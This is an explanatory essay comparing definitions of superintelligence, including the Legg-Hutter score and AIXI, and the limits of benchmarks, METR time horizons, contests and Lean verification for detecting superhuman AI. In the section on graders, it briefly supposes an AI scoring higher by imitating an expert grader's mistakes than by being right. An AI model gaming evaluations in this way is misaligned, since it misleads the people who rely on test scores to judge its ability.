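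Two later papers try to supply the missing list by dividing human thought into separate abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), also from Google, proposes a taxonomy of the important aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) also changes the comparison group to "a well-educated adult", whose skills the machine must match in both breadth and depth. Such lists suit AGI better than superintelligence. Examiners can use them to check whether a machine matches people, but the lists don't specify how far a superintelligence must exceed people or how to treat abilities that people lack.

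### A whole research field with ten years to work

Genewein and colleagues set a much higher standard in a June 2026 paper, which they have since revised. They define superintelligence as AI that exceeds large groups of experts, not just individuals, on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. They chose groups partly because one AI can run as millions of copies, and requiring it to outperform groups avoids the difficulty of deciding whether to compare it with a person or a crowd.

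They illustrate how high their standard is with a contest between a machine and "tens of thousands of well-coordinated expert-level humans", about as many as work in an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. The humans spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and "cultural artifacts", such as textbooks, available in 2010. The machine must reliably do better, and in less time, "say by a factor of 10 or more". A group of 30,000 would put in 300,000 years of work, and the machine would have to beat their result within about a year.

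The experts are limited to 2010 technology because people become more capable as their tools improve. If they could use the latest technology, every advance in AI would also strengthen the humans that AI has to beat. In the extreme case, they could build a superintelligence first and let it solve the problem, so no machine could ever outperform them. Genewein and colleagues judge that a group with 2010 technology could not build a superintelligence in ten years. The progress made between 2010 and 2020 is some evidence for this. In that time, the world's AI researchers got as far as GPT-3, a language model that wrote fluent paragraphs but often failed at simple reasoning. However, they were less coordinated than the imaginary group and were not all working on one problem.

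Nobody can hold this contest, however, because it requires 30,000 experts with no knowledge gained since 2010. Anyone applying the definition would have to estimate what the group would have achieved, and two people could reach different verdicts on the same machine by making different estimates. Genewein and colleagues say they want a coarse characterisation for discussing how AI might develop, and the definition is good enough for that.

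They also considered defining superintelligence by "human obsolescence", the point at which a system performs virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of humans. This is close to OpenAI's 2026 definition if the humans in OpenAI's definition have the same AI. The standard is at least as high as beating the group, provided that the humans know when to ignore the machine. If they could do better without it, they would ignore it, and the combined team would outperform the machine alone. The standard may be much higher, because people might still improve the results of a machine that is already far better than they are.

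Genewein and colleagues rejected this alternative because it raises the bar, perhaps by a lot, and because its name could wrongly suggest that people would no longer be needed. Even if people could no longer add any useful thinking, a superintelligence would still need them to use it to produce things that people find worthwhile. The second reason is an objection to the label more than to the test. The test has a practical advantage over the contest with 2010 because the people it needs exist.

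### Putting a number on the margin

Apart from the tenfold speed, neither group at DeepMind gives a unit for how much better the machine has to be. The forecasters behind the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) do. They predict when AI will reach a series of milestones, four of which concern ability at or above the level of the best humans:

- A Superhuman AI Researcher can fully automate AI research, and is as good as the top human researcher at choosing and interpreting experiments.
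- A Superintelligent AI Researcher is further above the top human researcher at a leading AI project than that person is above the median researcher. The gap is "2x greater".
- A Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, matches or beats the leading human experts at nearly every cognitive task.
- An artificial superintelligence is above the best humans by a gap "2x greater than the gap between the best humans and the median professional", again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

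In ordinary English, "2x greater" could mean twice as large or three times as large. The forecasters settle this in a footnote with a formula for the superintelligent researcher:

s(AI) − s(top human) = 2 × (s(top human) − s(median human)).

Here s measures ability in standard deviations above the median human researcher. The forecasters take the percentile that a researcher of that ability would reach among human researchers and convert it to standard deviations on a bell curve. The median researcher is at zero, so the AI has to be three times as far above the median as the best human is.

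If the project has 1,000 researchers, the best of them can be treated as standing at the 99.9th percentile, which is 3.09 standard deviations above the median. The AI must be three times as far above it, at 9.27. About one person in a hundred billion billion would be that good. Because a group that large is roughly a billion times the number of people who have ever lived, the forecasters ask readers to imagine drawing researchers from parallel Earths.

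The requirement also depends on how many people the project employs, so a company could raise the standard for superintelligence by hiring. With 100 researchers, the best is about 2.33 standard deviations above the median, and the AI needs to be only 6.98 above it, a level that about one person in 700 billion would reach. For the fourth milestone, the forecasters avoid this dependence on staff size by fixing the population. Their "median professional" is the median performer if everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance exam, had professional training in the task.

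Katja Grace couldn't see how to multiply the quality of a cake by ten. Standard deviations partly solve this problem by measuring quality by how rare it is among people. This works well as long as there are people to compare with. If a machine outperforms the best human, an evaluator can see that it is better but has no obvious way to tell whether it is five or nine standard deviations above the median.

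The forecasters are more practical about tasks. A TED-AI, if it appeared today with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. A superintelligence could do the same and would also exceed the best humans by the required margin. This is the only definition here that specifies the tasks, the people, the margin and the share of tasks. Employers could check the 95%, but the margin is much harder to check, and the forecasters call their model's translation from AI research ability to general ability "very rough".

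*What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter by the physicist Anthony Aguirre in *Keep the Future Human*, defines levels of AI without numerical thresholds. "Human-competitive" AI performs tasks at the average human level and sometimes exceeds it. "Expert-competitive" AI performs most tasks at the level of a human expert, with limited autonomy. Full AGI performs "roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level" without help. Aguirre stresses that this threshold is very high, since no person is an expert at everything, and compares it to the combined intelligence of a large group of top experts. Superintelligence, the next level, far surpasses human capabilities in all domains and outperforms "collective human expertise".

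Aguirre allows that superintelligence might be ahead in "generality, quality, speed, and/or other measures". Because of the "and/or", a machine that was only faster than the combined experts might qualify. At a minimum, he pictures many AGIs, each much more capable than the top human expert, running at 100 times human speed. The commentator Alan D. Thompson uses a far lower threshold in *Alan’s ASI indicators (first 50)*, counting a machine as superintelligent if it matches human experts in almost any field. Aguirre would call roughly the same machine an AGI.

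### The Legg-Hutter score

All these definitions depend on someone's judgement about which tasks count. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid that judgement by including every task a computer could set. They started from an informal definition, that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and expressed each part mathematically.

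An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program or a person pressing buttons. After each action, the environment gives the agent an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1. The agent always aims to collect as much reward as it can, and the environment determines which actions earn it. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. It does best by always guessing one if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess.

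The score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set E. The letter π stands for the agent. E contains all the environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the "reference machine". Υ, a capital upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

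The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight given to each environment. Each extra bit in an environment's shortest program halves its weight, so a ten-bit program gives a weight of 1/1,024 and an eleven-bit program gives 1/2,048. The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments and the total would be infinite. Legg and Hutter favoured simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. By this principle, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers for k = 1 to 4 and then 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to relate intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

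An environment's complexity doesn't determine its difficulty. The rules of Go fit on a page, but the game is very hard. An environment with thousands of elaborate rules would be trivial if it gave full reward whatever the agent did.

The following example has only three environments and uses invented numbers and programs far shorter than real ones. The specialist plays perfect chess and can do nothing else. The generalist is decent at simple tasks and poor at chess.

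| Environment | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward | First machine: program and weight | Second machine: program and weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate between two buttons | 0 | 0.8 | 2 bits, 1/4 | 3 bits, 1/8 |
| Find the way out of a maze | 0 | 0.6 | 3 bits, 1/8 | 4 bits, 1/16 |
| Win at chess | 1 | 0.1 | 6 bits, 1/64 | 1 bit, 1/2 |
| **Specialist's score** | | | **0.016** | **0.500** |
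| **Generalist's score** | | | **0.277** | **0.188** |

On the first machine, the generalist scores (1/4 × 0.8) + (1/8 × 0.6) + (1/64 × 0.1), or about 0.277, while the specialist scores 1/64. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue below a very basic program that records which actions have led to rewards.

The second machine has chess built in. If a program starts with 0, the machine sets up a game of chess. If it starts with 1, the machine runs the rest of the program exactly as the first machine would. The second machine can therefore do everything the first one can, using programs one bit longer. But chess now needs only one bit, so it accounts for most of the total weight, and the specialist wins 0.5 to 0.188 even though neither agent has changed.

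Legg and Hutter knew that K depends on the reference machine. They pointed out that switching machines lengthens the shortest programs by at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for reasonable machines. But K is an exponent in the score, so a difference of a few bits can greatly change a task's weight. When the shortest program for chess became five bits shorter, the weight of chess rose by a factor of 32.

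Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how heavily an agent's Legg-Hutter intelligence score can depend on the choice of reference machine. They described an environment in which the agent's first action takes it either to "heaven", where it gets the maximum reward forever, or to "hell", where it gets nothing. If the reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, every agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first action. They also proved that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, will come as close as you like to the top score on some reference machine. The proof uses an environment that behaves normally while the agent sticks to a particular behaviour, but permanently cuts off all reward if it does anything else. They concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

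That conclusion is a little strong for practical purposes. Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, and a committee could agree on a plain one, much as scientists agreed on the length of a metre. The harder problem they raise is that nobody had found a principled way to say which machines are natural. One proposal is to accept only machines that a short program can translate into some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. Genewein and colleagues mention that a different machine could shift weight towards environments that matter in the real world. This seems reasonable, but someone would then have to judge which tasks count, and the formula was meant to replace that judgement.

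### AIXI, and why nobody can compute the score

Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, which he named AIXI. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis and initially gives simpler ones more probability, using the same weights as the score. After each observation, it lowers the probability of the hypotheses that predicted something else. It then considers every sequence of actions and responses that could follow, and takes the action that leads to the most reward on average across the hypotheses. It therefore explores when new information is likely to increase its later reward. An agent designed for a particular environment can still beat AIXI there, because AIXI starts without knowing which environment it is in.

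Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, describe a continuum of intelligence that passes through AGI and then superintelligence before ending at AIXI. They use the score to explain why they don't need to draw exact lines between the three, but they don't try to calculate it.

No one could calculate the score exactly. To know K for an environment, you have to be sure you have found its shortest program. If you have a 900-bit program, you must rule out every shorter one. Some of those run for a very long time without producing anything, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a program will ever finish. A long search can find shorter programs, but it can't in general show that the last one found is the shortest. AIXI has to weigh all computable environments, so it is uncomputable too. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg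 and Veness, 2011) describes the score as "only asymptotically computable" and acknowledges that building a practical test from it is not straightforward.

Legg and Hutter specified the tasks but not the comparison group or the margin, so even an exact score would leave those two choices open. Someone would still have to find the score of a person or a research field and decide how far above it superintelligence begins.

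The score also measures learning, since the agent starts with no experience of an environment and collects reward while it works out what to do. Genewein and colleagues therefore say that AIXI should be compared with the method for building and training a language model, not with the finished model. Sutskever's superintelligent fifteen-year-old, who knows little but can learn any job, would do much better on this measure than in an exam on accounting or law.

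### Four hard cases

The table applies these definitions to four systems that are hard to classify. Where the people who proposed a definition didn't discuss a system, the verdict is based on their wording.

| Definition | AlphaFold | A large company | Expert at everything, better at nothing | Proves major theorems, fails at simple chores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Superhuman, but narrow | Not AI | Expert or Exceptional AGI | Depends on the share of tasks it fails |
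| Genewein and colleagues | No | Part of the comparison group | Between AGI and superintelligence | No, unless the chores are negligible |
| AI Futures Project | No | Not AI | TED-AI, if it matches the top experts | Depends on which jobs need the chores |
| Keep the Future Human | Narrow AI | Part of what it must outperform | Full AGI | No |
| Thompson | No | Not a machine | Superintelligence | Depends on whether the chores belong to a field |
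| *Universal Intelligence* | Low score | Has a score like any other agent | No threshold given | Depends on the reference machine |

AlphaFold is not generally considered a superintelligence, because it does only one thing. Morris and colleagues rate it as superhuman at that task, since it predicts a protein's structure from its sequence of amino acids better than the world's top scientists can. But it might only tie with the experts in the 2010 contest. The version of AlphaFold that made the breakthrough appeared in 2020, so tens of thousands of specialists who started in 2010 might conceivably have built something like it in time, though they would have needed much better chips than they began with.

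Morris and colleagues put Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small tasks online, at Level 0 because it isn't AI. They don't classify companies, but a company of 50,000 people would presumably be at Level 0 too. Legg and Hutter's definition, however, places no limits on how an agent works inside, so in principle a company has a score.

Genewein and colleagues fixed the technology at 2010 levels to keep the target from moving. This creates a different problem with companies, which continue to improve. A software company whose staff direct AI agents might one day do in a year what an equally large company could have done in a decade with 2010 tools. The company would then win the contest in software even if its AI could not win alone. An evaluator would have to work out how much the people contributed, which is what the rejected "human obsolescence" test measures.

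The definitions differ most on how to classify a system that performs at expert level, but no higher, in everything. Thompson would call it a superintelligence, and Aguirre would call it a full AGI. Morris and colleagues would put it one level below superintelligence if "expert" means the 99th percentile, and two levels below if it means the 90th. Bostrom's 1998 definition excludes it because it isn't smarter than the best human brains in any field. Genewein and colleagues grant that it would "arguably" be a form of superintelligence, but place it between their own definitions of AGI and superintelligence.

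Such a system would probably still be better than any human at some tasks. Suppose a drug company needs someone to settle a patent dispute that involves protein chemistry, Japanese law and a statistical error in a clinical trial. Many people are experts in one of these, but perhaps nobody is an expert in all three. The system is an expert in all three, so it beats every individual at the combined task. It therefore never exceeds the best human if the list contains only single-subject tasks, but often does if the list includes tasks like this one. Its owners could also run a hundred thousand copies, which together might outperform the crowd of experts in the 2010 contest without any copy getting smarter.

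The last case is the closest to current AI. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Genewein and colleagues mention that AI has also constructed a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. But in mid-2026, *The future of AI*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported that frontier models did not improve over 30 plays of the board game *Earthborne Rangers* and scored far below expert humans. Companies have since released stronger models, but the example illustrates uneven ability.

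Whether such failures matter depends on which tasks a definition counts and how it groups them. Morris and colleagues exclude physical tasks, so they would ignore a machine's inability to load a dishwasher, but they consider learning new skills essential, so failing to learn a game would count against it. The AI Futures Project counts jobs, most of which combine many tasks. A machine that can't keep track of what a colleague asked for last week might therefore fail at nearly every job because of one small weakness, while an inability to play board games would rule out almost no jobs.

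On an ordinary reference machine, the Legg-Hutter score may give more weight to proving theorems than to a simple chore such as washing dishes. The score gives the most weight to simple environments, but "simple" here means that a short program can describe the environment. A program that checks proofs in formal logic can be quite short, while one that simulates a messy kitchen would probably be very long.

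## What tests can show about superhuman ability

People who agree on a definition of superintelligence still need evidence that a particular machine meets it. Evaluators can set the machine fixed questions, compare its results with people's, match it against an opponent, estimate how long a task it can complete, or give it problems that nobody has solved. Each method stops working above some level of ability, where the machine may get every question right, the people in the comparison may be too weak to reveal much, or nobody may be able to mark the answers.

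### Benchmarks and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. It saturates when scores get so close to the maximum that it no longer separates one system from another. A ten-year-old and a professor of mathematics can both get full marks on a page of single-digit sums, so their scores don't show how much more mathematics the professor knows.

ARC-AGI-3 went from nearly impossible for AI to saturated, at least on one setup, in about six months. It is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve every game, but the best AI models scored under 1% when the benchmark appeared, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6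 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% on the standard setup (Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*) and 100% on the adapted one.

The setups differ in what the model can remember. On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it has chosen to keep. The adapted setup preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. OpenAI had investigated the difference in July because its model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at these puzzles despite having solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model had passed the first level on the standard setup. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when its reasoning was preserved.

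The adapted setup seems the fairer measure of what a model can do, since human players can remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The 30-point gap also means that a low score may only reflect the evaluator's failure to find the right setup, so it is weaker evidence of inability than a high score is of ability.

ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence of generality than most benchmarks because it tests how well a system learns something unfamiliar. GPT-6 Astra learned efficiently, using fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. But this doesn't show that it learns as efficiently as the best players, and all the games are small abstract puzzles. In mid-2026, Epoch AI found that leading models didn't improve over 30 plays of a board game, which suggests that learning one sort of game doesn't guarantee learning another.

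ARC Prize intends its benchmarks to measure the gap that remains between AI and AGI, and replaces each one as AI catches up. Its previous benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, also has little room left to measure progress. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the yearly ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 24.03% to 91.25%. Puzzles that are easy for people and hard for machines are a good way to look for human abilities that machines lack, but they can't show how far a machine exceeds people, because people can already solve them.

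### Which people took the test

A Microsoft study published in *Science* in October 2026 compared the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with a group of generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before they settled on a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, while the physicians, who had reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026).

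The AI led the physicians by 47 points on the hard cases and 33 on the typical ones. The lead was smaller on the typical cases mainly because the physicians scored 11 points higher on them, while the AI scored only three points lower. The size of a lead therefore depends partly on how difficult the cases are for the humans.

These results are strong evidence that MAI-DxO diagnoses such cases better than generalists do. They don't show that it would beat the right specialist for each case, as Bostrom's 1998 definition requires, or a hospital's specialists working together. They also don't show whether physicians using MAI-DxO would improve on its answers, which OpenAI's 2026 definition depends on. To place the system on DeepMind's scale, an evaluator would also need each physician's score, since one of them might have done far better than 36%.

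The study covers one part of medicine. A simulated case supplies a finding when someone asks for it, but a doctor with a real patient may have to notice a slight tremor or realise that the patient is leaving something out. Even a perfect score would not show that the system could treat patients or run a clinic.

### Contests

In a head-to-head contest, nobody has to mark the answers, because the rules determine who won. Chess players use the results to calculate Elo ratings. If one player is rated d points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game is

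1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91, a lead of 800 gives 0.99 and a lead of 1,200 gives 0.999. A match against the human champion would therefore barely distinguish a machine 800 points ahead from one 1,200 points ahead. But the two machines can play each other, and the stronger one would score about 0.91. Ratings can in this way keep measuring improvement long after the last human has lost.

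A game can show superhuman ability only if it is difficult enough. Competent adults always draw at noughts and crosses, and a superintelligence could do no better against them. A high rating is also based on results against ordinary opponents, so it may not predict results against everyone. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo, a Go program generally stronger than top professionals, in 14 of 15 games. Pelrine exploited a weakness that researchers had found by training another program to look for one. Musk defines a superintelligence as smarter than any human at anything, and by that definition those losses would have counted against KataGo.

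Most valuable work isn't a contest with rules that determine a winner. For example, two systems could debate immigration policy, but somebody would have to decide who won.

### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by how long tasks take skilled people. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which it succeeds on half of its attempts. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

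To find out how long a task takes, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do it as quickly as they can. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person needs two hours and another eight, it counts as a four-hour task. It then runs the AI on each task six times and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

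p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person would take, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the model would succeed at 94% of one-hour tasks, half of 16-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. If an employer needed it to succeed 80% of the time, the longest suitable task would take a person four hours.

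The horizon of the best public models was about an hour in March 2025. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put it at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The update also reported that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation tasks. That comparison is more direct evidence of superhuman ability than the horizon, because a person given 27 hours can also complete a 27-hour task.

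Horizons are becoming harder to measure because there are few long tasks that models still fail. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 soon afterwards, METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes this wide interval to the task set being nearly saturated. If a model completes most of even the longest tasks, its success rate never falls to half within the set, and METR has to guess where it would. By May, METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable, and the November tasks were partly a response to this.

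Tests with longer tasks are expensive because people have to do the tasks first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost more than a million dollars. If the 27-hour horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach about 270 hours in a year, or nearly seven working weeks. Having two people do each of 50 tasks of that length would take 27,000 hours, more than 13 years of full-time work for one person.

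The human completion times are also uncertain. METR's averages leave out failed attempts, and for some tasks it relies on estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results and found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles but the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate is therefore more trustworthy than the horizon lengths, but a claim that a machine has passed human ability depends on those lengths.

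*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* shows how fragile such a claim can be. It uses a different measure, the "intersection-based" horizon, which is the task length at which people start to do better than the AI. The figure in its title is about 844,000 years, but the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 would be 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people could do about twice as well as METR's testers on the longest tasks. Paying the human testers more might therefore change the result from vastly superhuman to well below human level, because a small shift in either of two almost parallel curves can greatly change where they cross.

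A longer time horizon doesn't directly show how far ahead of people an AI is either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that benchmark scores may show which of two models is better but not by how much. A definition that requires a machine to be "far" better than people can't be applied without knowing the size of the difference.

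METR's tasks are mostly software work, and they are tidier than real jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By that measure, their horizon on this work was about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success and finds that estimates based on METR's results are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

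Part of the gap may exist because METR's testers are new to each task, while a company's own researchers know the project and may finish the same work much sooner. The rest probably comes from the real difficulty agents have with vague instructions and with work that no program can score. In earlier research, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and when people judged their work as a whole.

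### When the machine is better than the grader

Kinniment and colleagues also tested work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of the tasks. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, they designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Yet METR also rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These findings are hard to reconcile unless a model could meet the bar with evaluations that were somewhat less than useful.

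METR's researchers could grade this work because they were still better at it than the models. Suppose an evaluator has a set of yes-or-no questions but no answer key, and grades an AI's answers by whether they match an expert's. The expert is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The AI scores 77%, because both are right on 76% of the questions (0.95 × 0.80) and both are wrong on 1% (0.05 × 0.20). A perfect AI would score 80%, and an AI that had learned to reproduce the expert's mistakes would score 100%.

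Such a test still has some use. A second expert as good as the first would score 68%, so the evaluator would correctly rank the AI above that expert. But an AI would score higher by imitating the first expert than by being right. This matters more as the AI improves, because a growing share of the disagreements between the AI and the expert are the expert's mistakes.

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Few people could quickly find two numbers that multiply to make 3,599, but anyone can check that 59 × 61 does. In Lean, a computer language for writing proofs, a small program checks that every step follows from earlier steps or from the accepted axioms. The check doesn't require any understanding of the subject, and it works the same way whether a student or a superintelligence wrote the proof.

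The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how far this method can go. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released the proof found with Claude as 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) describes how Lean's community certified it the next day. No referee could have read that much in a day, but people only had to check that the short formal statement at the end really was the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof contained no unapproved assumptions.

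The human baseline for this problem was exceptionally strong because mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis for 167 years. No laboratory could hire a comparison group like that. But Alpöge guided Claude for much of the work, so the credit is shared.

Famous successes also don't show how often AI fails. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems from many areas of mathematics, mostly with a single prompt per problem. The 722 manuscripts it posted in October contained solutions or progress on 372 of them, or about 9%, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). In theoretical computer science, AI has also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Scott Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November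 2026) reports another AI proof, of a conjecture about quantum speed-ups. These results show superhuman ability at some research problems across a wide range of mathematics, but they reveal little about generality outside it.

The Xena Project reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that only about 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts came with proofs that a computer could check. That left roughly 400 for people to examine. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, a kind of mistake that the proof checker Lean would reject in a fully formal proof. But passing Lean's check doesn't show that a theorem is worth proving or a proof worth reading. Lean accepts both the original Riemann proof and a version posted on 25 November that has 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original's length, though a mathematician would much prefer the shorter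 one.

Strategy and policy advice have no equivalent of Lean. If a finance minister asks an AI whether to fix the country's exchange rate and nearly every economist rejects its recommendation, the AI may understand the economy better than they do, or it may be wrong. Their disagreement doesn't show which. They could ask for its reasons, but a system that is better than they are at economics may also be better at making a bad argument sound good. Waiting ten years might not settle the matter either because, as in Altman's example of the presidency, there would be no control group.

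Diagnosis and forecasting lie between these extremes. Microsoft could tell that its AI outperformed physicians because the cases had established diagnoses. Anyone can compare a forecast of a 90% chance of rain tomorrow with what happens, without knowing more about the weather than the forecaster does. Evaluators can therefore detect superhuman ability in these fields once reliable answers are available.

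Companies can also train AI most easily on the tasks that are easiest to mark. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can verify answers and reward a model for getting them right. The most convincing evidence of superhuman ability therefore comes from the fields where AI is likely to be strongest. An estimate of its ability at diplomacy based on its record in mathematics would probably be too high.

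### A complete test

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) tries to turn the whole definition of superintelligence into a test. The name refers to the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they can use. Chojecki's scale runs from AAI-0, fixed automation, through AAI-4, full AGI, to AAI-5, superintelligence.

The evaluator sorts tasks into families and gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. The AI competes with a group of human experts or the best available automated system, under the same limits on cost. For each family F, the standardised margin is

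m(F) = (average AI score − average expert score) / (s / √n),

where n is the number of tasks in the family and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the AI's and the experts' scores from task to task. The AI passes a family if m reaches a threshold, for which Chojecki suggests 2. Coverage is the share of families that it passes, and AAI-5 requires coverage of at least 0.95.

Suppose a family contains 25 contract-drafting tasks. The AI averages 0.82, the experts average 0.80, and s is 0.10. The denominator is 0.10 / √25, or 0.02, so the margin is 1 and the AI fails. If the evaluator adds 75 similar tasks and the averages and s stay the same, the denominator falls to 0.01, the margin rises to 2 and the AI passes, even though it is no better at drafting contracts than before. With 10,000 tasks, a lead of 0.002 would be enough.

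The margin therefore measures how sure the evaluator can be that the AI is ahead, not how far ahead it is. Dividing by s alone would remove the effect of the number of tasks and give 0.2 in both tests. But someone would then have to decide how large a lead counts as superhuman, which a threshold for statistical confidence doesn't require.

Coverage depends just as much on how the evaluator groups the tasks. Suppose a system passes eight of ten task families. The other rows below show the same tasks grouped differently, on the assumption that each part of a divided family gets the same result as the whole.

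| Grouping | Families passed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 of 10 | 0.80 |
| One passed family split into five | 12 of 14 | 0.86 |
| One failed family split into five | 8 of 14 | 0.57 |
| The eight passed families split into 38 | 38 of 40 | 0.95 |

The system has the same abilities in every row. Chojecki's rules limit splitting slightly by requiring at least five tasks in a family. Splitting also shrinks each margin, because the new families have fewer tasks. If a family of 25 becomes five families of five, each margin falls by a factor of √5, or about 2.24, so the original margin must be at least 4.5 for all five to pass. A system with a large lead could easily reach that margin.

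Chojecki also requires the AI to pass every family, and acknowledges that this makes the 0.95 threshold redundant. Under this stricter rule, splitting a passed family can't make up for a failed one, but merging the two can hide the failure. Suppose the AI leads by 0.10 in one family of 25 tasks and trails by 0.02 in another, with s at 0.10 in both. The combined family has an average lead of 0.04 and a margin of about 2.4, so the AI passes and the results no longer show that it failed one of the original families.

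Five further conditions cover matters such as cost, coordination and the AI's ability to find new tools. One, on self-improvement, requires that in at least 80% of families the AI's gains from each extra unit of resources do not shrink, and that in the rest they shrink only slightly. A machine that far exceeded every expert but was no longer improving quickly would therefore not be a superintelligence on this scale, though it would be under most of the companies' definitions.

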